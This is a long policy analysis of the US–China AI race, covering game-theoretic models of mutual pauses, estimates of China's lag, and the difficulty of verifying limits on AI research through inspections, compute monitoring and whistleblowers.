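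Katzke and Futerman also give illustrative payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 10, mutual racing 1 and, as their argument requires, racing alone 2 and restraining alone 0. With those numbers, a state should show restraint if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will, compared with 80 per cent in the game above. They conclude that an agreement could work even if checks on it were far from perfect. That is a fair conclusion from their payoffs, but an official who doubts them has no reason to accept it. They say that most American politicians want a general lead in technology, which is different from a race to superintelligence. A general lead offers part of the benefit with less of the danger, so competing for one looks more like the prisoner's dilemma.

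Scholars disagree about whether advanced AI would give a state a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it won't let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. Nobody could test a disarming first strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, states have less reason to fear coming second. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still cause a war.

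Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate how bad loss of control must be before a pause serves a state's own interest. In their preprint, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that hits both sides. They measure the cost of the catastrophe against the value of winning safely. Applied to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these results for one set of their assumptions:

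- If the catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they may both pause or both race, depending on trust.
- If it costs more than 8.9 times that value, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner takes only 70 per cent of the prize, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. On Fearon's view, restraint is therefore easier.

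The result changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both raced, and the loss from a catastrophe is twice the value of winning. The leader should then pause, because it can expect to win without taking the risk, while the follower should race, because the pause is its best chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". It suggests that a larger American lead could make the United States more willing to slow down and China less willing.

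Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is growing, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is weaker for governments than for researchers and the public, because part of it is Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call to prohibit superintelligence. Researchers at the think tank RAND have also modelled the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, starts from the more pessimistic game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

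### How long could an agreement last?

Two governments that agree to pause still have to maintain the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how long they could do so under one set of assumptions. His model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through knowledge spillover, meaning the methods and results it picks up from the leader. Spillover closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows.

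Say the leader is 100 units ahead when it halts, and the follower is moving at 16.7 units a month. At a steady pace it would catch up in six months. But four-fifths of its speed, 13.3 units a month, comes from spillover. With 50 units to go, spillover supplies only 6.7 units a month, and near the end the follower has little more than the 3.3 units from its own research. The catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

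where *u* is the ratio of spillover to own research at the moment of the halt, and δ is the share of the gap that spillover closes each month. Here *u* is 4 and δ is 0.133, which gives about 12 months. In Gan's full version, where AI also speeds up research, spillover supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress and the answer is again 12 months.

The figures agree because Gan took the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgement and worked backwards to the 81 per cent, which nobody measured. In his simpler version, a lag of four months would imply 94 per cent and a lag of eight months 58 per cent.

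During a mutual pause the gap between the two sides stays fixed, but each may be tempted to cheat. Gan gives mutual restraint a payoff of 2.5, a successful breakout 3.2, a mutual race 1.0 and waiting while the other side advances 0.6, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other side restarts its research and both get 1.0. With a probability *q* of timely discovery, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which falls below 2.5 when *q* exceeds 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter a rational state from cheating even if they fail to discover two in three breakouts in time. How they might detect a breakout is a separate problem. Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff, and a country won't accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 points it gains from avoiding a race.

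Companies keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up with the leader faster. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a year, the follower has four times as many chips as it had at the start, while the leader has not advanced. If the follower starts cheating then, it needs 8.6 months to catch up instead of 12. Inspectors have less time to detect the cheating, so they have to look harder, which costs more.

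| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain from pausing runs out at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than keep pausing. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer pause. Its plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises as delaying superintelligence until 2040, includes a five-year halt from 2035.

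Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself and says that no evidence guides some of them, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If governments need two months to restart their research, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at Gan's baseline cost. Greater danger can also undermine the agreement. When Gan uses the much higher risks from his own simulation of a race, restarting is at first so dangerous that the threat to restart isn't credible, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

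Gan's conclusion that the time to respond can shrink while the visible gap stays the same is more robust than his dates. It also suggests that the agreement could address the problem by stopping the growth of computing capacity as well. The follower's catch-up time would then stay at 12 months, and the time to respond would no longer shrink for this reason.

In Gan's simulation, however, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the halted leader only temporarily. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the highest level of capability first, in month 39.6. The risk of a breakout therefore justifies such extensive monitoring only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack.

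### How far behind is China?

Estimates of how far China lags behind the United States range from almost nothing to about two years, partly because they measure different things. The research group Epoch AI compares the release dates of similarly capable models and finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, according to an analysis in ChinaTalk. The analysis puts the true American lead roughly two months higher, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

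Estimates of the American lead based on compute are usually higher. ChinaTalk reports IFP's calculation that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should put them 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese developers recover half of that lead by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the United States a tenfold advantage in compute, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated a lead of only three to six months, despite a fivefold advantage in compute. Both countries divide their chips among many companies, but the AI Futures Project expected China to start concentrating its chips in a single project, and building the best model depends on the compute available to one project.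 If China concentrated its compute better than the United States, it could catch up or even take the lead.

Comparing test scores can make the gap look smaller. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes the performance gap as "effectively closed". But two models with similar scores may be several months apart. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's best models were "several months or more" behind on a wide range of benchmarks.

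In June, officials told Axios, for *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap with American models faster than intelligence agencies expected. Trump told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot". Both can be true, since a nine-month lead is large in a field that moves this fast, and it may once have been larger.

### Could the United States slow down alone?

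In his first essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

ChinaTalk's analysis concludes that the United States has more room for restraint than its lead suggests, because Chinese developers gain so much from following closely. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind the leader to save effort. Chinese companies can distill American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, or buy older training data at a fraction of the original price. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held back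 their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh material, and the gap might hardly change.

A cap on American compute would erase more of the lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability needs a multiple of the compute used for the last one. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, or about three months for each of the four doublings. Halving American developers' compute would therefore shorten their lead by roughly three months.

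These arguments support different policies. Delaying releases may well preserve the lead, but it doesn't slow research inside the companies. A compute cap does slow that research, but a Chinese developer seven months behind would still have seven months of American work to learn from after the cap took effect, and it could use its own chips at full capacity.

American companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, new safeguards have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Companies can hide a model's reasoning more easily than its actions, such as editing a file or running a test, and Chinese developers can train on those actions.

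Gan's model also allows for unilateral restraint. A leader that slows down stays ahead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In his baseline, this takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But the lead would eventually shrink to almost nothing, leaving no time to react to a surprise.

The safety benefit of an American pause depends on whether the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other. In Gan's scenario, if it can, a 12-month pause spent on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe to 29 per cent, from 80 per cent when both countries race at full speed. If it can't, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent. The scenario is pessimistic, but it shows why someone who expects China to build dangerous AI anyway would see little point in American restraint.

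The American government may refuse to slow down even if it is months ahead of China. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the lead would need to be before the United States could slow its own development. Nobody had a clear answer, and she infers from current policy that they mean "the larger, the better". Amodei wants to make the lead as large as possible so that there is room to slow down, but anyone who follows that advice can always find a reason to extend the lead first.

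Qian traces the anxiety to other Chinese strengths that people mistake for a coming lead in frontier AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but chips are the tighter constraint. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Her argument explains why ChinaTalk's more encouraging estimate may change few minds, though it leaves out that an official may want a bigger lead because the estimates differ so widely, and a cautious person would plan for the smallest.

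### Do leads compound?

A six-month lead would be much more valuable if it grew by itself. METR found that AI already speeds up Anthropic's research, and a leader whose AI researchers are better than its follower's can use them to build even better ones.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when AI doubles its speed, and the follower gets equally good tools six months later. During those six months, the leader makes 12 months of progress at the old pace while the follower makes six, so the gap grows from six months of old-pace progress to 12. Once the follower has the tools, the gap stops growing. The follower now needs six months to cover that distance, so the leader is still six months ahead on the calendar, but its models are further ahead in capability than before. If the follower never gets the tools, the lead keeps growing in both time and capability.

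On Gan's assumed path of development, a six-month lead could grow into a large gap in capability. His index runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, a six-month lead corresponds to a gap of 0.06. If the follower stayed six months behind on the same path, it would have reached only 0.29 when the leader reached 1. The leader might be able to do a great deal with a six-month lead at that stage. But Gan assumes that progress accelerates, and a wider gap would also give the follower more to copy.

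There is little sign so far that a lead in AI compounds. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* judged in July 2025 that China's top models were only months behind the top US models, and most estimates from 2026 are similar. ChinaTalk finds that China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself, and this ability matters most for automating AI research. Scarce compute also limits what automated researchers can do, because they still need it to run experiments.

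However, this evidence mostly concerns public models, and heavy use of AI in AI research is recent. A company that kept its best research model private could gain a lead that wouldn't be visible from release dates until much later. Anthropic wants the United States to protect its advantage now. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, tighter controls on chips and distillation produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so its scenario needs independent support.

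A state that is slightly behind and expects automated research to widen the gap should want a freeze soon. The leading state has an incentive to delay a freeze while its lead grows, unless it also thinks that automated research is the most likely way to lose control of AI.

### Is there a race at all?

Some critics think the comparison misrepresents China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese state drive for superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could help to create one. He and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that race rhetoric can do damage even if nobody is racing, because it discourages cooperation on safety.

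In a trust dilemma, two governments could start racing without either changing what it wants. For example, both might show restraint while each thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the other will, but race if a year of speeches about winning lowers that estimate to 75 per cent.

Chan's testimony supports part of this view. He told Congress that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to achieve artificial general intelligence. They want AI to improve factories, hospitals, research and public services, and the armed forces also want it for their own purposes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that American concern about anyone misusing advanced AI became concern about China in particular, which helped justify the 2022 export controls.

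A Chinese company could race towards superintelligence even if the Chinese government had not set out to, and the government might then decide to support it. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Chip shortages also make China's intentions hard to judge, because a state that wants to race but doesn't yet have the chips may look much like one that doesn't want to.

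Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not trying to win a race, unilateral American restraint could let Chinese developers close much of the gap, because they would go on copying American methods to sell better products. But American officials would have less reason to expect a sudden Chinese effort to get ahead, and more reason to believe that China might agree to a limit it had little wish to break.

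Sarah Kreps, in the collection that includes Fearon's paper, argues for going faster. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before advanced AI arrives, when each state has to guess what the other has, and that a fast but transparent race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that the danger comes from speed, because competitors under pressure neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on transparency, which states in a hurry have little reason to provide.

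### What a freeze would mean for followers

A mutual pause can lock in the gap between states, which gives those behind less reason to accept it. In the game at the start, both states got 8 from mutual restraint. Suppose instead that the pause preserves the leader's advantage, so that the leader gets 10 and the follower 6, for the same total. If racing alone still yields 7, the follower now does better by racing, and the leader, knowing this, races too. The leader could keep the agreement viable by giving up more than one of its points, for instance by sharing access to its models or relaxing its export controls.

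Gan finds a similar effect. His agreement lasts until month 18.9 if each country expects to have half the control after a race. If the leader expects 60 per cent, the follower gains less from the pause and the agreement lasts less than three months. China would have another grievance, because American export controls are part of the reason it is behind. It might see a freeze as a way to make those controls permanent.

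Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the compute used for frontier AI and produced all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models. Other countries mostly rent access over the internet. When the US government banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks in June, users abroad had no say. A supplier's government can also attach conditions to access, such as limits on cooperation with Chinese companies, and the United Arab Emirates has accepted such terms. Attackers may obtain similar models anyway, so a country that loses access could be left without the best tools for defence against them.

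A limit on research would make it harder to escape this dependence. A country that hoped to build its own frontier model in ten years would have to abandon the plan or wait for permission from an agency in which the United States and China would probably have the most influence. Governments that want faster growth may object most, because they would give up future gains while richer countries kept the strongest models.

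On the other hand, many of these countries have no realistic chance of reaching the frontier, and a freeze would at least stop it from moving further away. They would also suffer from a catastrophe they had no part in causing. Their governments might reasonably support a limit that came with guaranteed access to existing models and a vote on when research could resume.

Open models give states another way to reduce their dependence on other countries. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that American restrictions may have made such models more attractive, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on local machines. MIRI's draft treaty would leave those copies in place but restrict work that makes frontier AI more capable or cheaper to run. A ministry that had built its tax or health services on an open model would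 want to know whether its engineers could keep improving it.

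## Can a limit on research be checked without exposing secrets?

Even if two governments would both rather pause than race, each needs to know whether the other has paused. Each could let the other's inspectors in, but an inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn what the centre does for the army or how a company builds its best products. When officials say that a limit can't be verified, they may mean that inspectors would miss cheating, or that they themselves wouldn't accept the inspections needed to find it.

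### Too little access or too much

Rival states could save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse because opening their bases and factories to prove they aren't cheating would also help an enemy defeat them. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain the refusals, because a state can dispel that fear by allowing such access.

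In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to find out. The chance of detection has to be high enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, beyond which the inspecting state learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement can work, even though both states would gain from one.

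Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough information that the two sides don't need inspectors. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because its leaders believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States therefore couldn't confirm that the programmes had ended, and its doubts contributed to the 2003 invasion.

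The secrets an inspection exposes depend partly on the country. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to harm a state with a free press and privately owned facilities less than a secretive state whose armed forces own its factories. By that reasoning, China might have more to fear from foreigners in its data centres than the United States would. American companies would still worry about their trade secrets, and the Pentagon would worry about exposing what it runs on their machines.

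### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain the difference with two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Distinguishability also depends on whether the military and civilian versions come from different production lines, whether their owners keep them in different places, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need more access to detect a violation.

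Inspections reveal more when a technology is highly integrated, meaning that it is widely built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Nuclear facilities are mostly separate from other military and civilian production, so inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's tanks or its car industry. Inspectors at a drone factory could learn about many other weapons and products.

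Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed character over the years, so the data cover 29 episodes.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| High | High | 16 | 16, including 3 with terms imposed on defeated countries | Warships, aircraft |
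| Low | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Low | High | 5 | 1, without any verification | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons |

A limit is hardest to check when a technology combines low distinguishability with high integration, because inspections then need to be the most intrusive and also reveal the most. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone".

Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could tell the military ones from the scientific ones. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. Armies and businesses also came to depend on satellites for many purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it couldn't verify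 a comprehensive ban, and that disclosing the necessary information could "create an unacceptable risk".

The pattern fits the theory well, but there are only five episodes, and Vaynman and Volpe did the classifying themselves. One of the five is motor vehicles, which governments seem never to have considered limiting. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only make weapons work better, such as electricity. States have not limited those either, but Vaynman and Volpe concede that states would have gained little by doing so.

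Foundation models are much like electricity in this respect, so the theory's conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system will probably look the same as a civilian one from the outside, and states won't want to show each other the code that would reveal which is which.

However, Vaynman and Volpe are writing about limits on military AI. A cap on all large training runs avoids part of the problem, because inspectors would only need to know how large a run was, not whether the model was meant for hospitals or missiles. Such a cap is easier to check than a ban on military AI, but it requires states to give up far more, since it also stops the civilian uses that governments want. Under a ban on certain kinds of research, inspectors would again struggle to tell what is permitted from what is banned,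 because both may use the same chips, code and people.

### Four stages of a foundation model

Hickey applies the two properties to foundation models. He thinks integration matters mainly once people deploy a model, whereas distinguishability varies at each of four stages.

The first stage is the inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Hickey rates distinguishability as low for data, very low for algorithms and low to medium for compute. The chips that run a climate model can also run simulations for military planners. But outsiders can look for compute. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and a frontier training run uses so much power and cooling that satellites and sensors might detect it. Algorithms leave no such trace, and a finished model's weights fit in a file small enough to copy or steal unnoticed. Data used in later training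 can reveal more about a developer's purpose than pretraining data can. For example, training a model on images of missile launchers suggests a narrower purpose than training it on a copy of the internet.

At the second stage, when the model has capabilities, military and civilian uses become harder to tell apart as models become more general. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help military medics decide which of the wounded to treat first. Even developers find out what a model can do only by testing it, and armed forces test theirs in secret.

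The third stage is the use case. Hickey rates distinguishability as high for hardware and medium for software. America's Aegis missile-defence system can do only a few things, so other governments can work out its purpose. An inspector who found a particular model running in a weapon would learn much less, because the weapon's owner could replace the software the next day.

The last issue is deployment. Hickey suggests looking at how much military capability improves when civilian models improve by a given amount. In 2024 he judged this ratio to be low because models were too unreliable for most military work. The Pentagon's more recent demand for the newest commercial models within 30 days of release suggests the ratio has risen. If so, a rival will have good reason to treat any better chatbot as a military advance.

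A limit on research applies mostly to the inputs, the first stage of the process. Hickey considers this stage the least threatening militarily, but its inputs the hardest to tell apart, especially in basic research. He expects that states may resist limits on research and development for this reason and because they value scientific advance. He would rather limit the weapons that use a model than the model itself. That could make war between states less likely, but it would not address the risk of a developer losing control of a model outside a weapon.

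### Why research is harder to see than training

A frontier training run takes thousands of chips, but about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s. Scher cites this figure from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who also works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in these models or their predecessors and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper.

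One of the 36 is the Transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. Its inventors trained all the models in their 2017 paper on machines with eight chips of an older type, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations altogether. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single one at full speed could do the same work in

(4 × 10¹⁹) ÷ 10¹⁵ = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours

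In practice it would take longer, since chips rarely run at full speed. But eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

Barnett's figures understate how much compute the research used. He counted published experiments, which leaves out most failures and much of the later testing at scale, and he couldn't include the private methods of companies such as OpenAI. But researchers working under a limit would probably waste less compute.

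Barnett found that the hardware used to develop a typical innovation roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide than eight. A secret group would also need far more than one server to learn which of its ideas worked at scale, and Scher expects the extra chips to make the group easier to detect.

Automated research could reverse this trend towards visibility. A secret project now needs both chips and experts, and experts may reveal it through their colleagues or travel, or report it out of conscience. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. An agreement reached before then would be easier to check than one reached afterwards.

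### How inspectors might look for banned research

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help, and groups them by target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Can miss a small or well-guarded project |
| Organisations known to do related work | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring of staff computers | Many are intrusive and could expose trade secrets |
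| Chips whose location is known | 5 | Review of training methods and data, monitoring of what models are doing | Mostly unready, and no help with hidden chips |
| The spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better security for weights and algorithms | May prevent or delay cheating without revealing it |

Scher says five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense. In one, national leaders would publicly declare that secret AI research is a serious offence, even for someone acting on orders.

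Governments could start using some of the other methods quickly, because whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work need no new technology. Scher's model for rewarding informants is a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to their families. An engineer who exposed a secret military laboratory would take a far greater risk than one who reported a fraud, so money alone might not be enough. Companies could also have several employees regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way, which would be cheap but wouldn't stop a determined cheat.

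Most methods for monitoring chips are not ready. Software might detect a forbidden experiment from a chip's power draw and memory use, but it would have trouble if the line between banned and permitted research was subtle. Governments could let chips run only approved models, but nobody can yet reliably show that a model cannot do AI research. Methods for proving which data was used to train a model also need more work.

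Automated code review comes closest to easing Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. An AI system would read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation, so no foreigner would see the code. The inspectors would still need proof that the system had read all the code and that nobody had fooled it. No one yet knows how to prove this without looking at the code.

Other mechanisms would intrude on people more than on machines. Researchers might have to accept monitoring software on their work computers, or work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher also considers lie detectors, although scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. He warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A democracy might find these measures hard to justify to its universities, even if its rivals agreed to them.

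One of Scher's preferred mechanisms would make small-scale cheating less useful. Inspectors would review large training runs on known clusters for methods that nobody had published or declared. A group that made a discovery on a hidden server then couldn't use it on those clusters without revealing itself. It could still use the discovery in a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge. He is unsure how easy verification would be overall.

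### How likely does detection have to be?

As in Gan's model, inspectors don't need to catch every cheat. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 8 points for complying, 10 for cheating undetected, and 4 if the other side catches it and the race resumes. If *d* is the probability of detection, cheating is worth

10(1 − *d*) + 4*d* = 10 − 6*d*

This is less than 8 when *d* exceeds one third. In general, the required probability is the payoff from undetected cheating minus the payoff from complying, divided by the payoff from undetected cheating minus the payoff from getting caught. The result depends heavily on the payoffs.

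| Payoffs | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 33% |
| Undetected cheating pays 20 | 75% |
| A state that is caught still gets 7 | 67% |
| A state that is caught still gets 8 or more | No rate is high enough |

The second row might describe a government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage. The third might describe a breakout that inspectors discover only after the cheating state has gained most of what it wanted.

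Several weak mechanisms can add up. Three that each have a 15 per cent chance of exposing a project would together have a 39 per cent chance if they worked independently. They probably wouldn't be independent, because a state that is good at hiding from spies is likely to be good at controlling its staff too. Scher doesn't estimate detection rates for his mechanisms, so it is unclear from his list whether they would pass the threshold.

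The calculation also leaves out how long a secret project takes. If it takes a year, inspectors need only a 3.3 per cent chance of finding it each month to have a one-in-three chance overall. If faster research cuts the project to six months, they need a 6.5 per cent chance each month.

Like Coe and Vaynman's model, it also leaves out false alarms. If an honest state has a 10 per cent chance of a false accusation that ends the agreement, complying is worth 7.6 instead of 8, and the required detection rate rises to 40 per cent. False accusations could easily happen with AI. A model that suddenly scores better on tests might be the product of banned research, but developers can't predict capabilities well enough to be sure.

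The most important omission is that inspections expose secrets. Suppose a state loses secrets worth 15 points if inspections are thorough enough to make detection certain, and proportionally less if they are lighter. It loses these secrets whether it complies or cheats, so the detection rate needed to deter cheating remains one third. But at that rate an honest state loses 5 points and is left with 3, less than the 4 it would get by racing, so no agreement is possible. If inspections that made detection certain exposed secrets worth only 6 points, the state would accept any detection rate up to two thirds, and the two sides could agree on a rate between one third and two thirds. Better monitoring technology therefore helps most if it reduces what inspectors learn about anything other than compliance.

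### Distrust of the other side

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, think an agreement to limit research would be a mistake. They expect China to sign one intending to break it. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies didn't. In their view, China would also gain from any rule that slowed the leader while China caught up.

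They add that treaties built on counting things don't suit AI. Inspectors can count missiles. But the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help to design a protein on the same day, and nothing in a country's inventory changes. What matters is computing time, weights, engineers and electricity, and they think inspections and ceilings work for none of these. (Claude wrote most of the section that contains this argument, as they disclose, which has no bearing on whether it is right.)

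Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, favour arms control but share some of this worry. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, such as the neutron readings used to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical. No measurement yet shows in advance that an AI system will do harm. Research on the inner workings of models may provide one eventually, but it hasn't produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

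These objections are strong against a rule about what a model may do or be able to do, but weaker against a cap on training compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, a policy that also depends on knowing where the chips go. They admit that enforcement is poor, and mention three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggled chips weaken export controls and could also supply a secret data centre.

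A state that expects its rival to cheat may still be able to reach an agreement with it. Coe and Vaynman point out that with sufficient monitoring, neither side has to trust the other or care about its intentions. In the example above, a detection rate above one third would deter China even if it were willing to cheat whenever it stood to gain.

Dodge and Hochberg have a better argument about what happens after detection. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. If the United States caught China cheating and did nothing, cheating would still be worth 10 points, and even perfect inspections would not deter it. An agreement would need a response that both governments believed would be carried out, such as resuming research at once.

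Chinese officials could have their own reasons to distrust inspectors. The United States already tries to hold back Chinese AI through export controls, and inspectors who mapped China's chips would also learn which controls were working and which data centres to attack in a war.

### Warning instead of a cap

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more hopeful about monitoring, though he would start with something less ambitious than a cap. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and governments could require operators to log how they use their chips. Future chips might use cryptography to prove how much training they had done without revealing the method.

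Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare any training run above a certain size before it starts. Both could still train whatever they liked. Because a state could train the same model openly, it would gain only surprise by hiding a run and would have less reason to cheat. Each government would get early warning of what the other was building and would be less likely to react in a panic.

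Even warning would suit only governments that expect to stay close together, with neither turning a small lead into a permanent one. A leader that hoped for a decisive advantage would give away part of it by announcing its plans, so American officials who want the largest possible lead may object to warning as well as to a cap.

Limited monitoring can also reveal more than intended. An analyst might work out from a series of declarations how often a laboratory runs experiments, and reported breakdowns would show how reliable a country's computing is. Someone could combine these records with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until a stronger AI system can interpret them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) made the general point that technology used to verify an agreement can also help a state gain a military advantage.

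Daley fears a vicious circle. Governments worried about spying would restrict the data they share, the gaps would leave doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. How much doubt is acceptable is a political judgement that no instrument can settle. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests while the United States asked for seven, and both figures reflected such judgements.

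His main remedy is to let the inspected country check what the monitoring system has collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but haven't shown that the method would work against a state's intelligence service. He also wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring systems together before anyone negotiates a treaty, to learn what the systems can detect and what information they leak.

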